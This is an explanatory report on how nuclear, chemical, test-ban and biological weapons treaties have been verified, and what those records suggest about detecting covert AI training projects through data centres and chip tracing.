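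The IAEA reports that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 190 states and carried out more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations. It has a few hundred inspectors and a regular safeguards budget of very roughly €150 million a year, a tiny fraction of the cost of a large AI data centre. The agency complained in a brochure that funding had not kept pace with demand, and the amount of nuclear material under safeguards is still growing.

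### What inspectors missed in Iraq and caught in North Korea

Before 1991 the International Atomic Energy Agency in practice checked only what a state had declared. Iraq declared the fuel for its research reactors at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, and inspectors came about twice a year and found it all in place. Meanwhile Iraq was running a large secret programme to enrich uranium, partly in buildings on the same site that routine inspections did not cover.

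Inspectors discovered the scale of Iraq's secret nuclear programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them much wider powers. In June 1991, a team photographed trucks driving away with parts of calutrons, machines that use giant magnets to separate isotopes, while Iraqi guards fired warning shots.

After invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq also planned to extract the highly enriched uranium from its declared fuel and build one bomb within months. When inspectors checked the fuel in November, the extraction hadn't started, so they correctly reported nothing missing. But Iraq could have done much of the work between two visits. Allied bombing in January 1991 ended the plan.

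In North Korea, by contrast, inspectors detected a false declaration. In May 1992 the country declared that it had separated about 90 grams of plutonium, in a single batch in 1990. Inspectors took samples at the Yongbyon laboratory where this had happened and used the americium in the plutonium to work out when it had been separated. Freshly separated plutonium contains almost no americium, but one of its isotopes, plutonium-241, decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years. After t years the ratio of americium-241 to the remaining plutonium-241 is therefore about 2^(t/14) − 1, or 5% after one year and 16% after three. The samples had several different ages, so North Korea must have separated plutonium more than once.

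American satellite photographs also showed two places that looked like disguised stores of nuclear waste. In February 1993 the agency asked for a special inspection of both, using a power it had long held on paper. North Korea refused, and a month later announced that it was leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It tested its first bomb in 2006. The inspectors had succeeded in detecting the cheating quickly, exposing the false declaration within a year of their first visit. They could do so because the cheating had left traces in a plant they were allowed to enter.

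### What the Additional Protocol changed

After Iraq, the agency wanted to check that a state had no secret nuclear work, as well as that its declared material was where it should be. The Additional Protocol of 1997 gives inspectors more information and access. States that accept it also declare their uranium mines, nuclear research, factories for parts such as centrifuges, and exports of sensitive equipment. Inspectors can visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours' notice for other buildings on a site where they are already working. At Tuwaitha, the two-hour rule would have let them inspect the other buildings. They can also swab surfaces for stray particles of nuclear material.

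South Korea's experience is some evidence that the Additional Protocol works. The protocol took effect there in February 2004, and within months the government admitted that its scientists had secretly enriched a tiny amount of uranium four years earlier. The government had to submit a fuller declaration under the protocol and presumably expected inspectors to discover the experiment. But South Korea was cooperative and the experiment was small, so the case is only weak evidence that the protocol would expose a determined cheat.

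The protocol is voluntary. At the end of 2024 it was in force in 137 of the states with comprehensive agreements, according to the agency's statement as reprinted by Energy Jobline (2025). The agency concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use, with no sign of secret activity, in 75 of them, and it was still evaluating the other 62. For 31 states without the protocol, it could conclude only that declared material was in peaceful use.

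Exemptions for small holders have also caused problems. A state with very little nuclear material can sign a protocol that suspends most inspections. In 2005 the IAEA's board decided that the original version was too lax, and the agency says it can no longer draw any conclusions about states that still use it. Treaties that exempt small clusters of AI chips could have the same problem, because inspectors need some access to confirm that an exempt holder has as little as it claims.

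Under Bashar al-Assad, Syria never brought an Additional Protocol into force, and it hid a reactor in the desert near Deir ez-Zor. Israel bombed the reactor building in 2007. IAEA inspectors visited in 2008 and did not return until August 2026 (Fayez and Dincel, *Syria grants IAEA access to Deir ez-Zor site for 1st time*, 2026). By then a new government had told the agency about leftover nuclear material and invited it in. The inspectors also saw several tonnes of uranium metal near Damascus (UNN, *The IAEA gained access to undeclared nuclear sites in Syria*, 2026). The agency could then establish, 19 years after the bombing, that Assad's government had concealed a reactor under construction, a plant to make its fuel and a fuel store (Associated Press, *UN report finds Syria was building a nuclear reactor in Deir el-Zour*, 2026).

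An Iranian exile group revealed the enrichment plant at Natanz in 2002, and Western intelligence services uncovered Libya's purchases of centrifuge parts the following year. Of the five best-known cases (Iraq, North Korea, Libya, Iran and Syria), North Korea's is the only one in which inspectors exposed the deception mainly through their own measurements, and even there American intelligence had suspicions first.

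This count is probably unfair to the IAEA. It leaves out governments that decided against cheating because they expected inspectors to catch them, and nobody knows how many there were. It also leaves out any programme that nobody has found. Inspectors have also been useful after others pointed them to a site, because their samples can turn a spy agency's allegation into evidence that other governments accept. In June 2025, for example, the IAEA concluded that Iran had failed to declare nuclear material at three places.

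### The chemical weapons inspectors

The OPCW has done very well at verifying the destruction of all declared chemical weapons, the last of which the United States destroyed in July 2023. Inspectors stayed on site while the destruction plants were operating, checked what went in and measured what was left. Their work was easier because the owners had declared these weapons themselves and wanted to be rid of them.

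Chemical factories are harder to monitor because many poisons and their ingredients have ordinary uses. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts the main ones into three schedules. Schedule 1 lists nerve agents such as sarin and other chemicals with almost no peaceful use, and no state may hold more than a tonne of them in total. Schedule 2 includes thiodiglycol, an ink ingredient that can also be used to make mustard gas. Schedule 3 covers chemicals that industry uses in bulk, such as phosgene, which killed soldiers in the First World War and is now used to make plastics.

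Companies report what they make above certain amounts to their governments, which pass the reports on to the OPCW. Inspectors choose plants to visit and usually give two to five days' notice. They compare records with equipment, look for signs that the plant could make something else, and sometimes take samples to check for Schedule 1 chemicals. With about 5,000 declared plants and roughly 200 inspections a year, inspectors would visit the average plant once every 25 years, though they visit riskier plants more often. These visits have not publicly exposed a weapons programme. They may deter companies from helping with one, but a government that wanted to make nerve agent would have good reason to avoid declared plants.

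#### The inspection nobody has asked for

To deal with undeclared sites, the convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection anywhere in another member's territory. The Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. This power is stronger than the one in MIRI's draft, where an inspection cannot begin until the Council approves it.

No state requested a challenge inspection between 1997 and July 2025, according to OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025), and there is no sign of a request since. In March 2026 five European governments formally asked Russia to clarify its compliance, a milder step under the same treaty article as challenge inspections, according to OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). Britain again accused Russia of using chemical weapons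 that November and, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*, asked the OPCW to identify who was responsible for chemical attacks in Ukraine.

The reasons for this are mostly political. An accuser may have to reveal how it knows about a site, and the host can delay access for up to 108 hours after inspectors reach the country, which gives it time to move or clean up a lot. If the inspectors found nothing, the accused government would claim to have been cleared and might demand inspections in return. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called the procedure "uncharted territory" even after the 2018 attack on Douma, which killed about 43 people.

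Governments have instead asked the OPCW for special missions, which need no such formal accusation, in Syria, Ukraine, Britain and elsewhere. Because the procedure has gone unused for so long, members have neglected the practical preparations for it. By May 2025, 51 members had not named the airport or border crossing where inspectors should arrive, although the convention requires it, and 107 had not said which radio frequencies inspectors could use.

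#### What Syria left out

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in September 2013, weeks after a sarin attack near Damascus. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemical agents, according to Defence24's *Assad's chemical legacy*. Inspectors verified that other countries had destroyed all the declared chemicals taken out of Syria, and that Syria had destroyed all 27 of its declared production facilities. But Assad kept using chemical weapons, as Koblentz (2026) points out in *Chemical Security Is National Security*.

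Inspectors could find gaps and contradictions in Syria's chemical weapons declaration by comparing documents, samples and interviews, but they could not make anyone explain them while Assad ruled. OPCW's *Progress in the Elimination of the Syrian Chemical Weapons Programme* (2026) reports that inspectors raised 26 separate problems with the declaration from 2014 onwards and had resolved only seven by May 2026.

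Inspectors' access to Syria improved after Bashar al-Assad fell in December 2024. The OPCW now thinks more than 100 places besides the 26 declared ones may have been involved in the country's chemical weapons programme. In May 2026 its inspectors found dozens of undeclared bombs and rockets at several of them. Three months later they verified the destruction of 42 unfilled bombs, the first chemical munitions destroyed in Syria under OPCW verification since 2014.

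Even a cooperative government can lose evidence. The OPCW had asked Syria to leave some undeclared items in place on a military base, but 75 undeclared cylinders had disappeared by the time inspectors visited the Aleppo area in January 2026 (OPCW, 2026). The Syrian army opened an investigation.

A budget shortfall may now interrupt the search. The OPCW is short of a quarter of its €83 million annual budget, largely because of missing American payments, according to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026). By October the United States had paid 20% of the €17 million it owed for 2026, according to *Missing US payments leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (The Times of Israel, 2026). The unpaid €13.6 million accounts for about two-thirds of the shortfall. The director-general told staff that operations, including deployments to Syria,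 would pause in December. When a body depends this heavily on one member's funding, missed payments can disrupt its inspections of other countries.

### Listening for nuclear tests

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 bans all nuclear explosions but has never entered into force, because nine of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not done so. Its organisation, the CTBTO, has still built most of the monitoring network, with 307 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories certified and operating.

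The CTBTO's monitoring network uses four methods. Seismometers detect waves travelling through the ground, underwater microphones detect sound waves in the oceans, and infrasound detectors register low-frequency pressure waves in the air. Other stations sample the air for radioactive particles and gases, which can confirm that an explosion was nuclear. When North Korea tested its first nuclear bomb in 2006, seismic stations detected the explosion at once, even though its yield was probably below 1,000 tonnes of TNT. About two weeks later, a station some 7,000 km away in northern Canada detected radioactive xenon consistent with the test. The network also detected all five of North Korea's later tests, according to the CTBTO (2026).

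The CTBTO's monitoring network can reliably identify explosions equivalent to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, around 3% of the Hiroshima bomb. In February 2026 American officials accused China of conducting a secret test at 9:18 GMT on 22 June 2020, with a seismic magnitude of about 2.75 (Arms Control Today, *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*). China denied it. The network had recorded two very small events twelve seconds apart, but both were far below the 500-tonne threshold, and the CTBTO (2026) said it could not determine their cause from that data alone. Dando, an outside seismologist interviewed by NPR (2026), could not confirm or deny a test either.

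A country can also muffle a test by firing the bomb in a large underground cavity. This can cut the seismic signal nearly a hundredfold, though digging the cavity is expensive (Redwood Coast Tsunami Work Group, 2026). The treaty provides for on-site inspections to settle such disputes, but nobody can request one until the treaty enters into force. The sensors have still made large tests very hard to hide, and they can detect a test without the testing country's permission.

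### What made cheating visible

Inspectors have been best at detecting cheating when the banned activity needed scarce material or a large plant, when it gave off a physical signal, and when they had a declaration to check against. AI chips have some of these features, but engineered pathogens have almost none.

| | Nuclear material | Chemical weapons | Nuclear tests | Engineered pathogens | AI chips |
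|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 8 kg of plutonium | Tonnes for a military stockpile | One explosion | One vial | 16 H100s running for two years |
| Scarce inputs | Yes | Some, but many have ordinary uses | Yes, a working bomb | No | Yes, while few factories can make them |
| Large plant | Usually | For a stockpile | A tunnel or shaft | No | For fast training runs |
| Physical signal | Distinctive particles, and heat from reactors | Residues that can last for years | Shock waves and radioactive gas | Little until people fall ill | Heat and power use, but these don't show what the chips compute |
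| Declared baseline | In nearly every state | In nearly every state | Not needed | No declaration that inspectors check | None yet |

Material accounting does not work for pathogens. Someone who takes a tiny sample from a laboratory freezer can grow as much as they want without leaving a noticeable shortfall in the laboratory's stock. Inspectors had great trouble uncovering Iraq's biological programme in the 1990s, even though it aimed to produce large stocks of agents that mostly do not spread between people.

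Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because they can be counted, whereas a few kilograms of plutonium can get stuck in a plant's pipes. If 16 of a data centre's 10,000 H100s were missing, inspectors who followed the IAEA's sampling rule and checked about 1,700 at random would have a 95% chance of noticing. This assumes they can tell a real chip from a fake or broken one.

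Counting chips against a declared stock detects theft but misses smuggled chips that nobody declared. The IAEA faced a similar problem in South Africa, which had secretly built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. Inspectors used years of operating records to work out how much enriched uranium the country should have had, and found no evidence that its declaration was incomplete. They could do this because the government opened its files and its former weapons staff answered questions, cooperation that neither Iraq before the Gulf War nor Assad's Syria would have given.

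These agencies are therefore a reasonable model for checking declared chips in cooperative states, but a poor one for finding a secret project. They would look worse even at the first task if a hidden weapons programme were discovered in one of the 75 states that the IAEA considers entirely peaceful, since those states have accepted its fullest inspections. There is no public case so far of inspectors using their own samples or inconsistent records to find an undeclared plant in a hostile state before a spy agency, defector or war revealed it. One or two such cases would be good reason to expect that an AI inspectorate could find secret sites without relying on the intelligence services of its most powerful members.

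## Whether a hidden biological weapons programme can be found

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, bans self-replicating weapons but has no inspectors to enforce the ban. A member that suspects another can ask for consultations or complain to the UN Security Council, where the accused state may hold a veto. Russia made the only formal complaint so far, in 2022, about American support for laboratories in Ukraine, and only China voted with it for an inquiry. Since 1987, members have also promised to exchange yearly reports on their laboratories and on unusual outbreaks, but little more than half do so, and nobody checks the reports.

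Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the Biological Weapons Convention's meetings since 2006, gives the treaty much of the credit for biological weapons never spreading as widely as people feared (*The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group*, CBW Events, 2026). But nobody can count the programmes that stayed hidden, and the largest known programme belonged to the Soviet Union, which had helped to write the treaty.

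### The Soviet programme

By 1974 the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation that made vaccines and medicines. It did make some, but it also developed biological weapons for the army at dozens of sites. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people. He said it had produced smallpox by the tonne, although the Soviet Union had been a leader of the campaign to eradicate the disease. Some specialists doubt parts of his account, but they agree that the programme was enormous.

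An early clue to the Soviet programme was an anthrax outbreak that killed at least 66 people in April 1979 in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals with a closed military laboratory. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat. American officials said in 1980 that they suspected a leak from the laboratory, but the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson, whom the CIA consulted, thought the meat explanation was plausible.

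Meselson could not investigate on the spot until 1992, when Russia let his team in. The secret police had taken the hospital records, but two local pathologists had kept tissue samples and notes. The team found that on the day of the suspected leak, most of the victims had been in a narrow strip about 4 km long, directly downwind of the laboratory. Farm animals had died further along the same line. By then, thirteen years after the deaths, President Yeltsin had admitted that the military was to blame.

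The programme itself came to light when Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain in October 1989 and described an operation far larger than Western governments had believed. Alibek moved to the United States in 1992 and confirmed much of his account.

Pasechnik's information led to an American and British visit to four Biopreparat sites in January 1991. The hosts denied everything, but at one site, in Siberia, a member of staff told the British inspector David Kelly that the laboratory was working with smallpox, which the World Health Organization then allowed only in Moscow and Atlanta. A few days of visits, guided by a defector's information, had produced evidence that years of satellite photographs had not. In 1992 Russia, Britain and the United States agreed to further visits to one another's sites, but these stopped within a few years and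 Russia never opened its military laboratories. The US government still accuses Russia of having a biological weapons programme.

### Iraq's missing growth medium

After the 1991 Gulf War, the UN Security Council created a special commission, UNSCOM, to find and destroy Iraq's chemical and biological weapons and long-range missiles. In April 1991, Iraq declared that it had no biological weapons. In August it admitted to some research, which it called defensive. Inspectors visited Al Hakam, a large, isolated plant that Iraq said would make animal feed, and were suspicious but could not prove anything.

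The proof came from sales records. In 1994 and early 1995 UNSCOM asked foreign governments and companies what they had sold to Iraq, helped by a tip that reportedly came from Israeli intelligence. It learned that in 1988 Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient mixture in which laboratories grow bacteria. Hospitals use it to diagnose infections, but Iraq's hospitals together needed less than 200 kg a year. Inspectors could account for about 22 tonnes, and the missing 17 tonnes would have lasted the hospitals at least 85 years.

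Iraqi officials said that somebody had ordered too much by mistake and that rioters had destroyed stocks in provincial hospitals. UNSCOM told the Security Council in April 1995 that it did not believe them. On 1 July Iraq admitted that it had made anthrax and botulinum toxin, but denied putting them into weapons. In August Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan. Iraq then admitted filling about 160 bombs and 25 missile warheads, and led inspectors to boxes of documents on a chicken farm. UNSCOM supervised the demolition of Al Hakam in 1996.

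Nuclear and chemical inspectors have a poor record of finding secret plants in hostile states. The nearest thing to an exception is a case in which inspectors used inconsistencies in records to make a government admit to a biological weapons programme, several weeks before a defector left the country.

UNSCOM's inspectors had powers that no treaty body has, because Iraq had lost a war. They could go anywhere in Iraq without notice, question staff, install cameras, and fly helicopters and an American spy plane overhead. Governments gave them intelligence, and some used the inspections for their own spying. Iraq could not freely sell its oil until the inspectors were satisfied. Even so, Iraq took more than four years to admit to its biological weapons programme.

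The same kind of accounting that had pointed to a real programme in 1995 later misled people. Iraq said it had secretly destroyed its stocks in 1991, but it could not show how much it had destroyed. In early 2003 the UN's inspectors thought that about 10,000 litres of anthrax might remain, and American officials cited such gaps as a reason for war. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group found no stocks and concluded that Iraq had probably told the truth about destroying them. Iraqi scientists told investigators that they had poured some of the anthrax away near one of Saddam's palaces and had been too frightened to say so.

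Iraq also needed tonnes of supplies from foreign companies to build its large stocks, and those companies kept records. A programme built around a transmissible virus would need far less, so its orders might not look unusual to suppliers.

### The protocol of 2001

While UNSCOM was at work in Iraq, the convention's members were negotiating an inspection system for everybody else. They had given the job to an Ad Hoc Group in 1994. Progress was slow. Diplomats put square brackets around words that somebody disputes, and in a draft on declarations by the BWC Ad Hoc Group (1997) the brackets enclosed the deadline, the future inspectorate and even the word "verification". In March 2001 the chairman, Tibor Tóth of Hungary, offered a compromise text of about 200 pages, which had three main parts:

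- Every state would declare its biological defence programmes, its highest-security laboratories, its vaccine plants and certain other sites that could be useful to a weapons programme.
- A new organisation would visit some of the declared sites, mostly chosen at random. A small team would give about two weeks' notice and stay for about two days. The visits would encourage honest declarations and were not meant to uncover weapons.
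- A state that suspected a violation could request an investigation, either of an alleged attack or suspicious outbreak or of a particular building. Inspecting a building would need the approval of a majority of the organisation's Executive Council.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected both the draft protocol and the approach behind it. He argued that visits to declared sites would not catch a country that was cheating, because the equipment is dual-use and the forbidden work would be done elsewhere. He also argued that inspectors might learn American drug companies' commercial secrets, or discover the United States' vulnerabilities by visiting its biological defence laboratories. He feared that the protocol would also weaken Western states' export controls on sensitive equipment.

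Supporters replied that nobody had expected the visits alone to catch anyone. Declarations would give investigators a baseline, and failing to declare a plant would be a violation whatever the plant contained. Managed access would protect secrets, as it already did in American chemical factories under the Chemical Weapons Convention. These arguments answer the objection about secrecy well, but they are weaker on detection because somebody would still have to find an undeclared plant before investigators could visit it.

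Britain and the United States both tested such inspections and disagreed about the results. British officials ran practice inspections at laboratories and drug companies in the 1990s and thought that inspectors could learn a lot without exposing secrets. Alan Zelicoff, a scientist at Sandia National Laboratories who had advised the American delegation, argued that the American trials had made innocent sites look suspicious.

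In September 2001 *The New York Times* revealed that a Pentagon agency had built a small germ plant in Nevada from commercially available equipment for about $1.6 million. The agency wanted to see whether a terrorist or a small state could build one unnoticed, and the plant made only harmless bacteria. The experiment supports Mahley's claim that visits to declared sites would miss a determined cheat. Other governments would also have wanted the United States to declare this kind of project.

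The Ad Hoc Group worked by consensus, so one refusal was enough to stop it. CBW Events' *Closure of WG7, some reflections* (2025) points out that under a different rule the group could have continued without the United States, as several delegations wanted at the time. A protocol that excluded the country with the largest biotechnology industry would have had a big gap, but it would have given inspectors two decades of practice.

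### The talks since 2022

Governments did not seriously return to verification until December 2022, when a review conference set up a new working group. Its subjects include compliance, scientific advice and help for poorer countries, and it also works by consensus. Members had agreed on about half of the draft report in December 2025, and had agreed or provisionally agreed on 93.5% of the text by the end of the August 2026 session. The chairman, Frederico Meyer of Brazil, told delegates that the last steps are the problem, according to an automatic United Nations transcript.

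The percentage is a share of the words, and some of the most important words are still disputed. Members disagree about trade sanctions and export controls, a dispute that helped to defeat the protocol, and about how much of the follow-up work should require consensus, a requirement that Russia and a few others want to protect. Iran has repeatedly reopened points on which it had no support. In August the United States raised questions about the phrase "legally-binding" in the passages on verification, even though President Trump had proposed in 2025 that an AI system should verify the convention. Agreement on individual paragraphs is provisional and lapses if members reject the report as a whole.

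UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, has scheduled the group's last session for 7 to 11 December 2026 in Geneva. As of 5 December, the session had not begun. The convention's members hold their annual meeting the week after the session and are due to set the dates of the 2027 review conference, which would have to act on any report.

Even if the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) talks succeeded completely, they would not create inspectors. Under the BWC Working Group's *Draft final report of the Working Group* (2025), an earlier version of the text, members would set up another working group to develop verification measures. It would consider compulsory declarations, on-site inspections, ways to investigate accusations quickly and perhaps a new agency, and would report to the review conference after next, due in 2032. The convention's permanent staff would grow from four people to seven.

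Failure could endanger the whole process, which Leonardo Bencini, the Italian ambassador who presided over the 2022 conference, warned in August "risks imploding". CBW Events' *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026) reports that some delegates are already wondering about a different forum, and suggests the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as an obvious choice. That treaty bans the use of biological weapons but not their possession, so it would be a poor basis for finding weapons laboratories, though a natural one for investigating attacks.

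The UN Secretary-General can already send experts to investigate when a state reports the use of chemical or biological weapons, though the full investigations so far have concerned chemical ones. In October 2026, Russia, China, Iran and 15 other states asked him to organise a review of the rules for these investigations, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. The core rules date from 1989, so some updating would be reasonable, but reopening them would also give governments that dislike such investigations a chance to add restrictions.

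### Screening DNA orders

While diplomats negotiate, several governments have begun to monitor the supply of custom-made DNA, which a modern weapons programme might buy. Laboratories order it from specialist companies, and screening means checking both the requested sequence and the customer. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to 2002, when scientists made poliovirus by chemical synthesis. Companies had screening software by the mid-2000s, but using it was voluntary.

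On 5 November 2026 the White House issued much stricter rules, which take full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* explains how they work. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences may buy synthetic DNA or RNA only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of the genetic code), verify their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Laboratory machines that print DNA may run only jobs that an approved screening system has authorised. A federal standards agency will test these screening systems by trying to evade them. An institution that breaks the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

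The rules do not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. A bill Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would require all gene synthesis providers to screen, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*. A similar bill is before the House of Representatives. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers would want to keep access to the American market. Trager hopes that trade penalties on badly regulated AI would have the same effect.

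*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out what the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio hopes to see by 2030. More than 80% of suppliers would screen both orders and customers, and 90% would recognise dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If the 90% applied only to suppliers that screen, up to 28% of all suppliers could still miss a dangerous order. The plan therefore also depends on keeping buyers from knowing which suppliers would miss one.

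Screening of DNA orders is aimed at individuals and small groups. A government could avoid it by making its own DNA or working from samples it already has. The records DNA companies keep may help an inspector more than their refusal of suspicious orders. Iraq could falsify its own records but not those of its suppliers, and the nearest modern equivalent to those supplier records would be eight years of orders from DNA companies. American suppliers will report suspicious orders to the FBI, but no international body has a right to see the orders.

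### Looking for outbreaks in sewage

Testing sewage can detect an infection before doctors diagnose it. In 2022 laboratories found poliovirus in London sewage samples over several months, although nobody in the city had become paralysed. Those laboratories were testing for a known virus, but a newer method, metagenomic sequencing, reads fragments of all the genetic material in a sample, so it could in principle detect a pathogen that nobody has seen before.

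Detection is difficult because almost all the fragments come from harmless bacteria. If a new virus accounts for one fragment in 100 million, a laboratory that reads a billion fragments will see it about ten times, but one that reads ten million will probably miss it. Reading more fragments gives earlier warning but costs much more. If infections double every four days, ten times as much sequencing finds the outbreak only about 13 days sooner.

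Those days could save many lives, but sequencing finds a pathogen only after it has infected people, so testing sewage would not reveal a weapon stored in a freezer. Finding an outbreak also doesn't prove that anyone broke the treaty. Scientists have sequenced the virus that causes Covid-19 millions of times, but governments still disagree about whether it came from an animal market or a laboratory.

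### Restricting mirror life in advance

No one has made a mirror bacterium, so governments could restrict work on one before there is anything to hide. In December 2024, 38 scientists recommended in *Science* that nobody try to create one, and that funders refuse to support the work, unless new evidence shows it to be safe. They thought a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away, though AI may have shortened that time.

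Their appeal has led to conferences and much support from scientists, but not to a treaty or an inspectorate, and compliance is voluntary. A scientist who made a mirror bacterium out of curiosity, not as a weapon, would not obviously break the Biological Weapons Convention.

A ban on mirror bacteria would be much easier to verify than a ban on weaponised smallpox or influenza. No hospital or vaccine company has a stock of them, so inspectors would not have to judge anyone's intentions, and finding a single one would prove a violation. Few laboratories have the skills to attempt making them, and those laboratories publish most of their work. It would be harder to decide how early in the research the ban should apply. Mirror-image molecules are useful in medicine because the body breaks them down slowly, and researchers disagree about which steps between a single molecule and a whole cell are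 safe. Verification would also become harder once somebody succeeded, because a mirror bacterium could multiply like any other.

### What would settle the question

Mahley's claim that inspectors cannot verify compliance with the biological weapons ban could be tested, but governments have never done so properly. Both sides rely on a few practice inspections from the 1990s and on the inspections in Iraq, where inspectors had extraordinary powers. The 2025 draft encourages states to hold more trials with industry and to share the results.

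A useful trial would have to measure false accusations as carefully as missed violations. Suppose inspectors check 1,000 laboratories, ten of which hide weapons work, and catch five of the ten. If they also wrongly accuse 5% of the innocent laboratories, or about 50, only one accusation in eleven will be right. For half of their accusations to be right, they could wrongly accuse no more than about 0.5% of innocent laboratories. To demonstrate that accuracy with 95% confidence, they would need to inspect about 600 innocent laboratories in a row without a false accusation, which would take three years at the rate the OPCW inspects chemical plants.

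Volunteer governments could meanwhile hide mock programmes, using harmless organisms, at some of the sites. One group of inspectors would follow the rules of the 2001 protocol, and another would have powers like UNSCOM's. If neither group found the mock programmes, Mahley would have been right, and the money would be better spent on vaccines and clean air. If only the second group found them, compliance with a biological weapons ban would be verifiable in principle, and the remaining obstacle would be persuading states to give inspectors that much access. Some of the mock programmes should occupy only a room or two, because finding something the size of Biopreparat would be little evidence that inspectors could find a transmissible virus in one freezer.

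Trials with willing hosts cannot reproduce the lies and fear that inspectors met in Iraq. Russia would provide better evidence on such conditions if a future government let investigators into the military laboratories that have stayed closed since the 1990s. They could then compare their findings with thirty years of American intelligence allegations and learn how often outside suspicions are right.

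## Whether forbidden AI development can be found

Training a leading AI model still takes a building full of chips, while a virus can be kept in a freezer, so inspectors should find some forbidden AI projects more easily than a secret weapons laboratory. They would have the best chance of finding large undeclared data centres, a lower chance of finding forbidden work in declared ones, and the lowest chance of finding research that a few people could do with a handful of chips.

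### Undeclared data centres

A big data centre leaves traces long before it starts operating. The owner has to buy the chips, and builders have to put up a hall and cooling equipment, which satellites can photograph. An Nvidia H100 chip, with its share of the server and cooling, draws roughly 1.4 kilowatts, so ten thousand of them need about 14 megawatts, about as much as 10,000 American homes. A government could put the site underground, but it would still have to get rid of the heat.

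A developer might hide a project better by splitting it up. If it spread 30,000 chips over 100 buildings, each would hold 300 and draw about 420 kilowatts, no more than a small factory. Engineers are getting better at training one model across distant sites, so the buildings could work together, though less efficiently than a single site. Many verification proposals therefore start by tracing the chips and rely less on spotting suspicious buildings.

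The most optimistic published figures come from Plan A, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project released in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree to regulate AI jointly. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, whose author wrote some of the scenario, the two governments could trace 98.5% of existing chips, because most are in giant data centres and customer records would lead to the rest. In notes to a podcast about the plan, Rodriguez and Cox estimate that about 99% of the computing power that matters for AI is in data centres large enough to declare.

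Neither figure measures the chance of finding a secret project. The missing 1.5% would consist largely of chips that somebody had tried to hide, so it would not be a random sample. The forecasters remain quite unsure how a covert project would fare.

How much the missing chips matter depends on the treaty. China probably had computing power equal to about two million H100s at the end of 2025, so missing 1.5% would leave the equivalent of around 30,000 undetected. The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project with that much computing power would need more than a decade to reach runaway self-improvement and a decisive advantage. MIRI's treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, and the same computing power could complete a forbidden run in about nine hours. Finding 98.5% of the chips would therefore be enough for Plan A, but not to enforce MIRI's limit.

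### What smugglers have got away with

The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but smuggling shows that it has not kept track of them well so far. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. That is about a third of China's AI computing power and about 3% of the world's.

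Epoch estimated the number of diverted chips in two ways. It added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say left the legal supply chain, the equivalent of nearly 300,000 H100s, and scaled up the total to account for unnoticed cases. It also estimated how many dealers were selling restricted chips in China and how many chips each one sold. The first method gave a median of 530,000 and the second 700,000. The agreement is reassuring, but both methods depend on guesses about undetected activity. Epoch assumed that investigators and reporters had noticed about a quarter of the diverted chips, and allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. It based the estimate of a quarter partly on detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud.

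Two cases, both still allegations, account for most of the chips on Epoch's list. In March 2026 American authorities arrested Yih-Shyan Liaw, a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro, and two colleagues, according to BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling*. Prosecutors allege a scheme to divert $2.5 billion of servers. The other case concerns Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors. Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Ordinary stocktaking can evidently reveal a gap of about 50,000 processors, though it can't show where they went.

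On-site inspections do not always help. One broker's $120 million order for a Chinese appliance company was large enough to trigger an inspection by Nvidia's staff, but Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

Many smugglers use simple methods. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, reported that sellers had relabelled shipments as tea or toys, and found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese marketplaces. C4ADS (2026), which investigates illicit trade, identified 50 shipments, worth a total of about $13.4 million, that passed through Vietnam, India and Malaysia on their way to Hong Kong and China. At the prices in the Super Micro case, that is roughly a thousandth of Epoch's total. American officials have hidden tracking devices, some the size of a smartphone, in shipments, but Fortune (2025) reported that they do this only in selected shipments already under investigation.

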